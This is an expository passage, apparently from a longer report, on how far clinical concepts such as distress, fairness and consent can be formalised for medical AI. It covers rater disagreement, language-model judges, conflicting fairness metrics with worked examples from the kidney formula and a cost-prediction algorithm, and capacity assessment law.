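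Borgohain and Mariathas investigated why physicians disagreed. Differences in how strict individual physicians were explained only 2.4% of the variation in their judgements, and medical specialty made little difference. Missing information mattered more. Physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases where a conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded, compared with 13.2% where nothing was uncertain and 13.4% where medicine itself had no clear answer. This is encouraging because designers can often supply missing facts. However, missing information accounted for only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, most of which remains unexplained.

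HealthBench Professional, OpenAI's successor to HealthBench, uses clinicians' own queries. According to *MDIA* (2026), OpenAI selected 525 tasks from 15,079 conversations. *InclusionMed* (2026) reports that physicians write separate scoring criteria for each case. Answers by physicians score only 0.437 out of 1. This suggests that even competent answers can differ greatly from what another expert would look for, though it does not measure disagreement directly, since a busy physician may write less than the criteria reward.

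Psychiatrists can disagree much more. In the study by Jafari and colleagues, three psychiatrists rated 360 of AI models' answers to mental-health messages, using five-point scales for qualities such as empathy and the severity of potential harm. They had the same detailed instructions and a 90-minute session to align their ratings. Their agreement ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 on a measure where 1 is perfect and anything below 0.40 is poor. They disagreed most about answers on hallucinations and suicidal thoughts, and least about answers on ADHD.

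The lowest figure was for whether the AI made its own limits clear. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 answers a score of 2, including 163 of the 170 that a colleague scored 4. Interviews showed that the stricter psychiatrist wanted the AI to state explicitly that it was an AI and not a professional, whereas the colleague was satisfied if it did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Both had read the same text and knew the same facts, so they disagreed about the standard, which makes the term subjective in the sense used in this reference. Three raters are too few to show how common each view is among psychiatrists.

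### Agreement that a rubric creates

Other clinicians agreed far more closely on a similar task. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) had six clinicians assess 90 simulated conversations between chatbots and users, most of whom were at some risk of suicide. The clinicians scored 0.77 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, compared with the three psychiatrists' 0.147 on a version of the same measure. A language model applying the same instructions scored 0.81 against the clinicians' consensus.

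The instructions probably explain most of the difference. Bentley and colleagues gave their clinicians a form with 30 specific items, such as whether the chatbot asked at least one clear, direct question about safety. The form also classified a failure to remind users that they were talking to an AI as suboptimal but unlikely to cause harm, which settled in advance the question that had divided the psychiatrists. Raters who follow such a form can agree even if they don't share its standard, and someone with a different view of what chatbots should do for their users could write another form and get equally good agreement.

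The results have other limits. All six clinicians worked for Spring Health, the company whose researchers ran the study, and received feedback on their consistency during the study. When two clinicians disagreed, the most common split was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm". The language models used as judges missed between 15% and 23% of the ratings that the clinicians' consensus placed in the most harmful category.

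### Language models as graders

How closely language models agree with human graders depends heavily on what they are grading. In *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026), a model and trained annotators agreed on 95.4% of 3,864 narrow items about the answers of a single AI system. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) found that a jury of models agreed with expert panels more closely than a second set of human panels did, but the jury's chance-corrected agreement with the experts on safety was only 0.33.

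Agreement falls when a grader has to decide how much missing information matters. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) compared four models with clinicians on 50 answers. Against the stricter of two independent clinicians, the best single model had a chance-corrected agreement of 0.55, while GPT-5.5 had 0.26 and passed 17 answers that the clinician rejected. With so few answers, these figures are imprecise. According to the study, all four models could also agree with each other and still be wrong.

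AI models that judge whether a condition is met often disagree with each other. In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026), the best model matched or exceeded the agreement between physicians on some of the five tasks, but no single model did so on all of them. On one set of diagnostic cases, Gemini agreed with physicians 68% of the time, while Claude and GPT-5 each did so no more than 30% of the time. A hospital that changed its model supplier could therefore change which patients count as safe without changing any formula.

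### Whether people repeat their own choices

Even one person may not give a stable answer. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people to choose which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in features such as their number of dependent children, years on the waiting list, and the years of life they stood to gain. Each session contained 60 choices. The same six came up twice in every session, in a different order and layout so that participants would not recognise them.

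The 404 people who completed at least three sessions changed their answer to the same case about 6–20% of the time, depending on the case. They changed their answers least often when seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other, and more often when the features were evenly divided. Simple models trained to predict each person's choices made more errors for people whose answers shifted. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) had earlier used the same kind of repeated choices over ten sessions.

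Some of this is surely inattention, although Keswani and colleagues excluded anyone who failed their attention checks. People may also change their answers as they think. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) reports interviews with people as they reasoned about such cases. One participant said that a patient's future working hours should not matter, but then began using them as a sign of quality of life after the transplant. A system that had stored the first answer would follow a view the participant no longer held. Keswani and colleagues say that whether an AI should follow the earlier preference, the later one, or neither depends on why the preference changed.

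These participants were members of the public making hypothetical choices, so the figures may not apply to clinicians. In HealthBench, no physician judged the same case twice, so it is unclear how much of their disagreement comes from individual physicians being inconsistent. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists re-examined breast biopsies they had already diagnosed. For one borderline type of abnormality, they repeated their original diagnosis only 53% of the time.

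### Whether better models will settle it

Language models have improved quickly, and many people expect them to supply reliable values for predicates soon. This is reasonable for some of them. *InclusionMed* describes a test in which a program checks whether an AI agent made the correct changes to a patient's record. The question of whether an order is in the record has a definite answer, and a better model will get it right more often.

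Measuring accuracy on a predicate like "distressed" or "agreed freely" requires an agreed answer, which researchers have to construct. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) compares each of three senior physicians with the shared judgement of the other two, and asks a fourth to decide when those two disagree. *LiveMedBench* (2026) compares two physicians by labelling one "Ground Truth" and the other "Predictor", and notes that swapping the labels does not change the result. These are sensible ways to measure agreement, but the reference answers are themselves other physicians' opinions.

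A model's apparent accuracy can vary greatly with the reference it is compared against. The review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reports that one model agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority of experts only 51% of the time. Improving the model could not settle which of these figures is its real accuracy.

Better models could still make decisions more consistent. The judges in the study by Bentley and colleagues scored between 0.92 and 0.98 when they rated the same conversations five times, which is more consistent than most people. A hospital might reasonably prefer one consistent standard to three psychiatrists with different ones, but it would have to decide whose standard the model should apply. Averaging the psychiatrists' ratings does not avoid that decision, because a model trained on the mean of a 4 and a 2 would learn to give a 3, which neither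 psychiatrist thought was right. Jafari and colleagues recommend methods that preserve the disagreement, so that a model might report that two out of three psychiatrists would consider an answer safe. Somebody would still have to decide what the system should do when the psychiatrists disagree.

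## Fairness and the choice between incompatible definitions

Researchers have defined fairness in several ways, all in terms that software can count, so it may look easier to formalise than distress or capacity. But a system that meets one definition often has to fail another. Somebody therefore has to choose which definition Fair(S) stands for, because the formula for a "responsible" system did not specify one.

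### Four definitions

Suppose a program flags patients who may have a disease, so that a clinic can invite them for tests. The patients belong to two groups, A and B. In the formulas below, P means "the probability of" and the bar means "given".

Demographic parity requires the program to flag the same share of each group:

P(flag | A) = P(flag | B)

*Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) lists four other names for this measure, of which "statistical parity" is the most common. Checking it does not require knowing who is ill. It suits an offer that both groups need equally, such as a reminder about flu vaccination. But if the disease is twice as common in group A as in group B, flagging equal shares of both means missing ill people in A or testing too many healthy people in B. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*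 (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2024) uses a looser version in which the ratio between the two shares must reach a set value, commonly 0.8.

Equal error rates take the disease into account:

P(flag | ill, A) = P(flag | ill, B)

P(flag | well, A) = P(flag | well, B)

The first line requires equal sensitivity across groups, so an ill patient has the same chance of being detected whichever group she belongs to. The second requires equal false-positive rates, so a healthy patient has the same chance of an unnecessary biopsy.

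Calibration applies to programs that give a risk score instead of a flag. For every score s,

P(ill | score s, A) = P(ill | score s, B)

A stricter version also requires this shared probability to equal s. If the program gives 100 patients in each group a risk of 30%, about 30 in each should turn out to be ill. A doctor can then read the score the same way for everyone. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) points out that calibration does not depend on how anyone later uses the score. The counterpart for a yes-or-no flag is predictive parity, which requires flagged patients to be equally likely to be ill in both groups.

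Individual fairness compares people instead of groups. *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011) states it as a limit on how differently a program may treat two patients x and y:

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

M(x) gives the probabilities of the possible outcomes for patient x. D measures how far apart two patients' outcome probabilities are, and d measures how far apart the patients are. Patients who are nearly alike must have nearly the same chance of being flagged.

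Somebody has to define the distance measure d. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) assigns this task to the people who set the policy and warns that it is not simple. Suppose a man comes to an emergency department with chest pain and a woman comes with nausea and breathlessness. They are far apart if d compares symptoms, so the program may treat them differently, but they may be close together if d compares their chances of having a heart attack. *Providing a Philosophical Critique and Guidance of Fairness Metrics* (2021) raises the same question of what "similar" means and mentions a proposal to bring in a human arbiter.

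### What a fairness verifier certifies

Individual fairness is the easiest of the four definitions to turn into a search. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes a verifier that looks for two similar people who get different outcomes from the model. The model passes if the verifier proves that no such pair exists.

*NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) describes verification software that includes a tool called FairNNV. FairNNV starts from one person's record and builds a set of variations on it, for example by changing the person's sex. It represents the set by a centre, the directions in which values can move, and limits on how far they can move. It then passes the whole set through the trained network, layer by layer, to find every output the network could give. If all of these outputs lead to the same decision, FairNNV issues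 a certificate for that person.

Tumlin and colleagues tried this on two small neural networks trained on US census data, which are not health data. When only the sensitive attribute could change, FairNNV certified 89% of inputs for one network and 87% for the other, in under a second each. They then let the remaining values vary as well, by up to a tolerance ε:

| Tolerance ε | Certified, smaller network | Certified, larger network | Time per input, larger network |
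|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 87% | 86% | 2.6 seconds |
| 0.05 | 69% | 71% | 22 seconds |
| 0.10 | 22% | 27% | 99 seconds |

If fairness means treating similar people alike, some violations are unavoidable, because a classifier has to change its answer somewhere and anyone close enough to that boundary has a near neighbour on the other side. *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles* (Zhao, Toda and Kitamura, 2025) therefore counts a violation only when the model's confidence is above a threshold. Its method applies to models built from many decision trees, which are popular for the kind of tabular data that hospitals hold. Such a model divides all possible inputs into boxes and gives the same answer throughout each box. An SMT solver finds the pairs of boxes that contain violations, and the method uses them to calculate upper and lower bounds on the share of inputs that the model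 treats fairly. These bounds are more useful to a developer than a single counterexample, but they cover all possible inputs rather than actual patients, so combinations of values that no patient has can affect the result.

The certificates have a more basic weakness. Most of these tools treat two people as similar if they differ only in a protected attribute such as race, perhaps with small differences elsewhere. Boetius and colleagues point out that a model can trivially pass the strict version of this test if its developers withhold the attribute from it. Such a model could still rely on postcode, which predicts race well in many cities.

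The test can also fail a model that gives the right result. The World Health Organization's usual cut-off for anaemia is a haemoglobin level of 130 grams per litre for men and 120 for women who are not pregnant. A program that applies these cut-offs to a patient with a level of 125 will report anaemia if the patient is recorded as male but not if recorded as female. A fairness verifier would record a violation, although most doctors would want this behaviour.

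Group definitions need a different kind of proof because the share of positive decisions depends on who the patients are. The verifier that Boetius and colleagues built for demographic parity therefore takes a probability distribution of inputs as well as a network. It divides the inputs into regions and calculates bounds on the network's output in each. It adds a region's probability to the share of positive decisions if the region certainly leads to "yes", and excludes it if the region certainly leads to "no". It splits the undecided regions and repeats the process until the bounds are tight enough to determine whether the ratio between the groups' shares reaches 0.8.

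These bounds are certain, unlike the results of a statistical test on a sample. But on a desktop computer, the verifier took up to 30 minutes for census models with seven or fewer input variables and more than an hour for one with eight. Hospital models often use dozens of variables. FairNNV does not yet cover group definitions, and NNV3 cannot handle the attention layers that large language models depend on.

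The proof also holds only for the assumed distribution. Suppose a model flags everyone over 65 and nobody else. If 20% of each group is over 65 in the assumed population, the model satisfies demographic parity exactly. At a hospital where 30% of group A and 15% of group B are over 65, the same model flags group A at twice the rate of group B.

A verifier does not repair a model that fails a fairness check. *Correct-By-Construction* (2025) gives this as a reason to build fairness into training instead. Either way, developers have to decide which definition of fairness to prove.

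### Why the definitions conflict

The conflict appears even in a simple case. Among 1,000 patients from each group, 20% in A and 10% in B have the disease. The program has a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 10% in both groups, so it meets the standard of equal error rates.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Ill | 200 | 100 |
| Ill and flagged | 160 | 80 |
| Well and flagged | 80 | 90 |
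| Chance that a flagged patient is ill | 67% | 47% |

The program fails predictive parity because a third of flagged patients in A do not have the disease, compared with more than half in B. If the next step is an invasive test, these patients will undergo it unnecessarily.

The cause is arithmetic. Let p be the disease rate and PPV (positive predictive value) the chance that a flagged patient is ill. Out of N patients, the program correctly flags p × sensitivity × N and wrongly flags (1 − p) × FPR × N, where FPR is the false-positive rate. Dividing wrong flags by correct ones must give (1 − PPV) / PPV. Rearranging produces the equation at the centre of Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*:

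FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × sensitivity

If PPV and sensitivity are the same in both groups but p differs, the false-positive rates must differ. To give B a PPV of 67% while keeping sensitivity at 80%, the equation requires a false-positive rate of 0.111 × 0.5 × 0.8, or about 4.4%. The program could then wrongly flag only 40 healthy people in B instead of 90.

The clinic may not be able to achieve this. A stricter threshold for B would reduce false alarms but would normally miss more ill patients, so keeping the sensitivity at 80% would require a better test. The clinic could instead equalise at 47% by letting the false-positive rate in A rise to 22.5%, but that would send another 100 healthy people in A for tests without helping anyone.

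Demographic parity conflicts with both of the other standards here. The original program flags 24% of A and 17% of B, a ratio of 0.71, which is below the usual threshold of 0.8. After the correction for predictive parity, it flags 12% of B, and the ratio falls to 0.5. The clinic could bring the original program up to 0.8 by flagging 22 more healthy people in B, chosen at random. In *Fair by design*, Kaas, Burr and colleagues (2024) warn that developers can easily game formal definitions, especially demographic parity, by selecting people artificially.

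This problem became widely known through a dispute over COMPAS, a program that US courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated high-risk. The company behind COMPAS replied that a high-risk rating was equally accurate for both groups (predictive parity). Chouldechova showed that both could be right. In the data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so a program with predictive parity was bound to have unequal error rates.

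Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores. Their three conditions are that the scores are calibrated in each group, in the stricter sense, that ill people have the same average score in both groups, and that healthy people do too.

The reason these clash takes only a few lines. Let y be the average score of ill people and x that of healthy people, each the same in both groups. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its disease rate p, so

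p × y + (1 − p) × x = p

which rearranges to x = p × (1 − y + x). If two groups have different values of p, this can hold for both only if the bracket is zero. Then x = 0 and y = 1, so every healthy person scores 0 and every ill person scores 1. Suppose instead that ill people average 0.6 and healthy people 0.1. The average score in A is then 0.20, which matches its disease rate, but in B it is 0.15, half as much again as the true rate of 0.10.

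Kleinberg and colleagues stress that their result does not depend on how the scores are produced. A panel of experienced doctors assigning risk scores to patients would face the same conflict as a program.

### When the conflict disappears

Their theorem allows all three conditions to hold in two cases, perfect prediction and equal disease rates across groups. Prediction in medicine is rarely perfect. If the disease rates are equal, giving everyone the same score satisfies the conditions, but that score is useless to a doctor, and a more informative one may not satisfy them. The conditions can also hold approximately if prediction is nearly perfect or the rates are nearly equal, so a small difference in disease rates may not matter much in practice.

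Chouldechova's equation also allows a yes-or-no flag to have the same PPV and sensitivity in every group if it never gives a false alarm. Its PPV is then 100% in every group, and its sensitivity can be equal even if it misses many ill people. Some confirmatory tests come close to this, but screening tests do not, because they are designed to catch more disease even if that means more false alarms.

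Disease rates may also be equal once the clinic compares similar patients. If group A has more disease only because its members are older, the rates will match within each age band, and a program can then have equal error rates and predictive parity within every band. Chouldechova notes that all her criteria can be applied in this conditional way. But somebody has to decide which differences to adjust for. Most people would accept adjusting for age, but adjusting for income is more questionable, because poverty may be why one group is sicker.

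The conflict also matters less when one kind of error is clearly worse. If a flag leads to a free blood test, a missed case is far worse than a false alarm, so equal sensitivity is a reasonable priority. If it leads to a note in the record that the patient may be misusing opioids, patients who are wrongly flagged could lose pain relief, so the false-positive rate deserves more attention. None of the formulas accounts for what happens after a flag.

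### An algorithm that predicted cost

So far we have assumed that the records correctly show who is ill. A program can meet a fairness standard exactly and still be unfair if its developers chose the wrong thing to predict.

The best-known case comes from Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*. US hospitals and insurers used a commercial algorithm to find patients who would benefit from a care-management programme, which provided extra nurses and appointments for people with complex needs. The algorithm predicted the cost of each patient's care. The hospital in the study automatically selected patients who scored above the 97th percentile for the programme. The researchers compared the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients with their medical records.

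At the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients had 26% more chronic conditions than white patients, an average of 4.8 compared with 3.8. This gap arose because less money had been spent on Black patients, about $1,800 a year less than on white patients with the same number of conditions, partly because they had poorer access to care. In a simulation that removed the gap in health at each score, the share of automatically selected patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

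This algorithm would have passed many fairness checks. It did not use race as an input, so changing a patient's recorded race could not change the score. It was also nearly calibrated for its target, cost, because Black and white patients with the same score went on to have similar costs. The bias appeared only when the researchers replaced "cost" with "chronic conditions" in the calibration formula. Nothing in the original formula would have prompted a verifier to make that substitution.

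The developer repeated the analysis on a national data set of about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the problem. It then worked with the researchers to try a target that combined health with cost, which reduced the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients at the same score by 84%. New York's insurance and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth, whose subsidiary sold the algorithm, and demanded evidence that it did not discriminate.

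The new target is an improvement but not a neutral measure of need. Doctors record only the conditions they have diagnosed, so people with poor access to care may be sicker than their records show. A count of conditions also does not show who would benefit most from an extra nurse. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three versions of the algorithm on different targets, and the share of Black patients in the highest-risk group ranged from 14% when the target was total cost to 27% when it was the number of chronic conditions. The choice of target therefore mattered about as much as many choices between fairness metrics would.

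### Race in the kidney formula

Nearly everyone who saw the data agreed on what had gone wrong with the care-management algorithm. The dispute over kidney function was harder to resolve because people who accepted the same measurements disagreed about what equal treatment required.

Doctors judge kidney function by how much blood the kidneys filter each minute. Measuring this directly is slow, so laboratories estimate it from creatinine, a waste product in the blood. The standard US formula from 2009 had this form:

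estimate = 141 × creatinine terms × 0.993^age × 1.018 (if female) × 1.159 (if Black)

The last factor raised the estimate for Black patients by about 16%, because Black participants in the original studies had, on average, better measured kidney function than others with the same creatinine level. A higher estimate makes a patient look healthier. In the United States, people can start building up waiting time for a kidney transplant once their estimate falls to 20. A blood test result that gave a non-Black patient an estimate of 20 gave a Black patient of the same age and sex an estimate of 23.2, so the Black patient could not yet start building up waiting time.

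In *New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race*, Inker, Eneanya and colleagues (2021) fitted a replacement on data from both groups without using race:

estimate = 142 × creatinine terms × 0.9938^age × 1.012 (if female)

The creatinine terms also changed slightly. The researchers then compared the formulas with direct measurements in people whose data they had not used for fitting. The table shows the median error in millilitres per minute, adjusted for body size.

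| | Black patients | Other patients |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 formula | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high |
| 2009 formula without the race factor | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high |
| 2021 formula | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high |

A verifier that changes a patient's recorded race and checks whether the result changes would fail the 2009 formula and pass the other two. But if fairness means that errors should be similar in both groups, the 2009 formula does best, because the gap in error between the groups is 3.2 under that formula and 7.5 under the 2021 formula. For Black patients, the typical error is almost the same size in the 2009 and 2021 formulas but in the opposite direction.

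The direction of the error matters a great deal, though. An estimate of kidney function that is too high can delay a referral or a place on the transplant list. One that is too low can lead doctors to reduce or withhold a drug, and can prevent a healthy person from donating a kidney. The 2021 formula shifts the risk for Black patients from overestimates to underestimates, and exposes other patients to more risk from overestimates. Another objection to the race factor, not shown in the table, was that race is a social category that clinicians often recorded at a glance, and that a patient with one Black parent had no correct box to tick.

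A task force of the two main US kidney organisations recommended the 2021 formula for all adults. The national transplant network then banned race-based estimates and told hospitals to correct the waiting times of Black patients whom the old formula had disadvantaged. The Associated Press reported in April 2024 that more than 14,300 people had had their waiting times corrected, by an average of two years.

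Adding a second blood marker, cystatin C, could also ease the conflict. Inker and colleagues found that it made the estimates more accurate and reduced the difference between the groups without using race. This fits the theorem on risk scores, in which the conflict fades as prediction improves. However, the second test costs more, and not every laboratory offers it.

### What discrimination law leaves to judges

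Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2021) argue in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* that European Union law does not settle which definition of fairness a developer should use. They reviewed the case law on indirect discrimination, which occurs when a rule that looks neutral puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage.

To decide such a case, a court has to determine which group is at a disadvantage, whom to compare it with, whether the disadvantage is serious enough, and what evidence is sufficient. If the claimant succeeds on these points, the other side can still defend the rule as a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. Wachter and colleagues found that judges answer these questions case by case and have avoided fixed numerical thresholds. The 0.8 threshold is only a rule of thumb from US employment guidance. Proving that a model's ratio is above or below 0.8 would therefore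 not establish whether the model complies with EU law.

They regard this flexibility as a strength because it lets courts respond to new kinds of disadvantage. It also means a developer cannot extract a complete specification from past judgements, because courts settle part of the rule only as they decide new cases. The scope of protection varies too. The EU's directive on racial equality covers health care, while its directive on age, disability, religion and sexual orientation covers only employment.

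Despite their paper's title, Wachter and colleagues propose that developers routinely calculate a fairness metric, conditional demographic disparity, as evidence for judges and others to interpret. It compares a group's share of the people who were refused something with its share of those who received it. In the example above, if the flag brings a useful test, B makes up 52% of the patients who were not flagged and 41% of those who were. Developers then repeat the calculation within categories such as age bands to see whether the difference remains. Software can do these calculations, but people decide which categories are legitimate and whether a remaining difference is justified.

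This division seems right for court cases, but few patients bring one. A patient whom an algorithm did not select for extra care will usually not know that it assessed her. The courts' case-by-case approach therefore offers little guidance to a hospital that has to set a threshold before anyone has complained.

### Choosing a metric in the open

Those who favour formal metrics can reply that any threshold produces some pattern of errors across groups, even if nobody has chosen a fairness metric, and that people cannot challenge the intended pattern unless someone states it. Doctors who decide without a program also produce such a pattern, usually without measuring it. On this view, an imperfect metric that the affected people helped to choose is better than discretion that nobody has to explain. Kaas and colleagues make the related complaint that the developer of COMPAS has not published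 its reasons for favouring some measures of fairness over others.

The reply is convincing but limited. Chouldechova herself calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one", yet her equation lets people see the trade-offs of each option. In the example, a patient group would need the numbers to discuss whether 50 fewer false alarms in B would be worth a given number of missed cases.

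The kidney task force's work is probably the best clinical example of such a choice. *A Unifying Approach for GFR Estimation* (Delgado, Baweja and colleagues, 2021) describes how the task force worked for ten months, took evidence from patients, clinicians and scientists, and narrowed 26 approaches to five. It judged these on six published criteria, including accuracy, the consequences for care, and how far each approach centred on patients. Someone who thinks the task force gave too little weight to the errors for other patients can find the figures and say so. But the task force was considering one formula with a few inputs and had the resources of two national organisations. A hospital with 50 algorithms could not repeat the exercise for each.

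Kaas and colleagues offer a method meant for more routine use. They illustrate it with a program that helps clinicians predict which patients with type 2 diabetes will develop high blood pressure. Developers, clinicians and patients use a shared map of fairness questions at every stage, from choosing the problem to monitoring the system in use, and record their reasons in a structured argument that outsiders can contest. The questions cover more than error rates, including effects on people other than patients, such as the clinicians who use the program. The process would have given someone a chance to ask why an algorithm meant to find sick people was predicting cost. The illustration is not a trial, so it cannot show whether the method makes patients' care fairer.

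Participation can also become a formality if the people consulted lack the relevant figures. In *Trustworthy AI in Health*, Colbert, Druga and colleagues examined Vara, an AI system used in Germany's breast-cancer screening programme, which invites about 14 million women. They found some public evidence on how its performance varies with age and breast density, but none on how it varies across ethnic or socioeconomic groups. They also considered an independent fairness assessment infeasible because the system is proprietary. Women in the programme could therefore agree that equal sensitivity across groups matters most to them, but be unable to find out whether Vara provides it.

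Colbert and colleagues also looked at Limbic Access, a chatbot that collects information from people who refer themselves for talking therapy in England and helps to classify their problems. Studies of its use reported that completed referrals rose by 29% among ethnic minority users and 179% among nonbinary users. This is good evidence about access, which demographic parity concerns, but it does not show whether the chatbot classifies these users' problems as accurately as everyone else's. A person who completes a referral but ends up in the wrong treatment may not be better off.

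## Consent as capacity, understanding, free choice and purpose

A signed consent form proves little more than that someone signed it. Under the consent formula of Adedeji and colleagues, the patient must also have decision-making capacity, have adequate information and agree voluntarily. Consent is also given for a particular purpose, so a patient who lets a hospital use her records to treat her has not agreed to every other use. Software can store some evidence about each condition, but the evidence is much better for some than for others.

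### Capacity for one decision at one time

The *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, which applies in England and Wales, contains an unusually clear legal test. A person lacks capacity "in relation to a matter" if, at the time in question, she cannot make that decision for herself because of an impairment or disturbance of her mind or brain. She counts as unable to decide if she cannot do one or more of the following:

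- understand the relevant information, including the likely consequences of each choice and of not choosing;
- retain that information, even if only for a short period;
- use or weigh it in making the decision;
- communicate the decision by any means.

The *Mental Capacity Act 2005 Explanatory Notes* call this a "functional" test because it concerns how the person decides. An unwise decision does not by itself show incapacity, and nobody may treat a person as unable to decide before taking all practicable steps to help her.

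The capacity predicate therefore needs to include the decision, d, as well as the time, which gives Cap(p, d, t). A man with dementia may be able to decide whether to wear an activity monitor but not whether a company may pool his data with other people's. If the hospital's software has only one yes-or-no field for capacity, the entry will be wrong for one of these decisions. The predicate should also default to true, because the Act presumes that a person has capacity until someone shows, on the balance of probabilities, that the person lacks it. The legal test, like the predicate, has only two outcomes, so an assessor who is 51% sure that a patient lacks capacity must reach the same conclusion as one who is 99% sure.

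Software can easily store who assessed a patient's capacity, when and for which decision, what help the patient received, and the assessor's reasons. Whether the patient can "use or weigh" the information is harder to capture. A woman with anorexia may be able to recite the dangers of losing more weight and still give them almost no importance. *Beyond Principles*, which discusses ethical decisions in anorexia, points out that rigid thinking and ambivalence caused by the illness can interfere with capacity. But people without any illness also accept serious risks for things they value. The assessor has to decide whether the woman is weighing the information and reaching an unusual conclusion, or whether the illness is preventing her from weighing it.

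### How closely assessors agree

In research studies, capacity assessments are more consistent than the psychiatrists' ratings of chatbots' answers discussed in an earlier section. Marcó-García, Ariyo and colleagues (2024), in *Decision making capacity for treatment in psychiatric inpatients*, reviewed 20 studies, ten of which measured agreement between assessors. Most used the MacCAT-T, a structured interview that covers understanding, appreciation, reasoning and expressing a choice. Five of these reported Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance as Krippendorff's alpha does, with values from 0.85 to above 0.95.

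In most of the ten studies, however, the assessors judged the same interview. Doctors who see a patient separately may ask different questions, and the patient's condition may change between visits. Agreement can still be high, as when two interviewers saw the same 55 patients up to a week apart and reached a kappa of 0.82. Everyday practice is probably less consistent, because many doctors do not use a structured interview. *Medical Decision-Making Capacity in Early-Stage Alzheimer Patients* notes that there is no standard procedure for judging whether these patients can consent, so doctors can differ widely in what they count as capacity.

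Good agreement between assessors also does not settle where to draw the line. The MacCAT-T has no official cut-off. Marcó-García and colleagues describe a sample of 215 inpatients in which a very low cut-off on the interview score classed four people (1.86%) as totally incapable of consenting to treatment, while Irish legal criteria classed 75 (34.9%) as lacking capacity. A program that received only the assessors' answers could not determine which standard they had used.

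The review also casts doubt on the consent formula's separation of capacity from information. In three studies, about 25% of patients could not express a choice between two medications and no treatment. In one of these studies, the share rose to 37.5% when the researchers gave patients more information. A clinic that discloses every known risk may therefore better satisfy the information condition but leave fewer patients with the capacity to use the information.

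Capacity also changes over time. Among 160 patients in another study, 24.3% lacked capacity at admission but only 5.4% at follow-up. A value stored at admission would soon have been out of date for many of them.

The problem also arises in cancer care. *Medical Decision-Making Incapacity among Newly Diagnosed Older Patients with Hematological Malignancy* reports that 28 of 114 older patients having their first chemotherapy for blood cancer scored below full competence in a structured interview. Half of these patients were only one level below it, and whether they could validly consent would depend on the standard applied.

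### Attempts to automate the assessment

Language models have come fairly close to expert panels on written cases. Aydogan, Sevindik and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Decision Support in Legal Capacity Assessment*, gave three models summaries of 234 people whom Turkish courts had referred for assessment. The models judged whether each person needed a guardian, which is a broader question than whether someone can consent to one treatment. Their kappas with the medical boards' recommendations were between 0.60 and 0.73. The most accurate model matched the boards in 86.3% of cases, though recommending full guardianship for everyone would have matched them in 65.8%.

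The models did badly on guardianship requested by the person concerned. Article 408 of the Turkish Civil Code lets adults request it if old age, disability or serious illness prevents them from managing their affairs. The boards recommended it for 27 people, and the models identified only about 30% of these cases. They usually recommended guardianship for mental illness or deficiency instead, which requires no request. The summaries left out whether the person had made a request, because the court files did not record this systematically. Aydogan and colleagues think this only partly explains the failure, and that the models also gave too much weight to diagnoses and too little to the abilities people still had.

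The models repeated 94–97% of their answers a month later, so asking again would rarely have exposed a mistake. The summaries also contained the specialists' findings, such as impaired insight and judgement, so people had already done the most difficult part of the assessment for them.

*Weak-Supervision Expectation–Maximization Framework for Identifying Decisional Vulnerability in Older Emergency Department Patients* (Sandlin, Arze and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to work without such findings. Its model estimates the risk of incapacity from information recorded on arrival, such as vital signs, urgency and the patient's main complaint. The study covered 51,195 emergency patients aged 65 or over. Given one patient who lacked capacity and one who had it, the model assigned the higher risk to the patient who lacked it about 85% of the time.

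But nobody had tested these patients' capacity at the bedside. Three clinicians read 2,000 of the records afterwards and labelled each patient as having capacity, lacking it or uncertain. The evaluation left out every case on which they disagreed, so the 85% applies only to the clearer ones. Sandlin and colleagues call the label a proxy and intend the model only to suggest who needs a proper assessment. Even for that purpose, the model would miss most vulnerable patients at the cautious setting they chose. The English Act would not allow the model to do more, because under the Act nobody can establish incapacity merely from a person's age, or from a condition that might lead others to make unjustified assumptions.

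Text also leaves out much of what an assessor would notice. *Benchmarking large language models against practicing clinicians on psychopathological assessment* used simulated psychiatric interviews to compare ten models, which read the transcripts, with clinicians, who watched the recordings. The models marked symptoms as "not assessable" more often than the clinicians did, especially when assessing the symptom depended on observing the patient. That answer is sensible, but Cap(p) has no value for "not assessable".

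### Disclosure and understanding

Hospitals can log disclosure in detail. Software can prove that a patient received version 4 of a leaflet on Monday, scrolled to the end and signed on Wednesday, but this doesn't show that she understood the leaflet.

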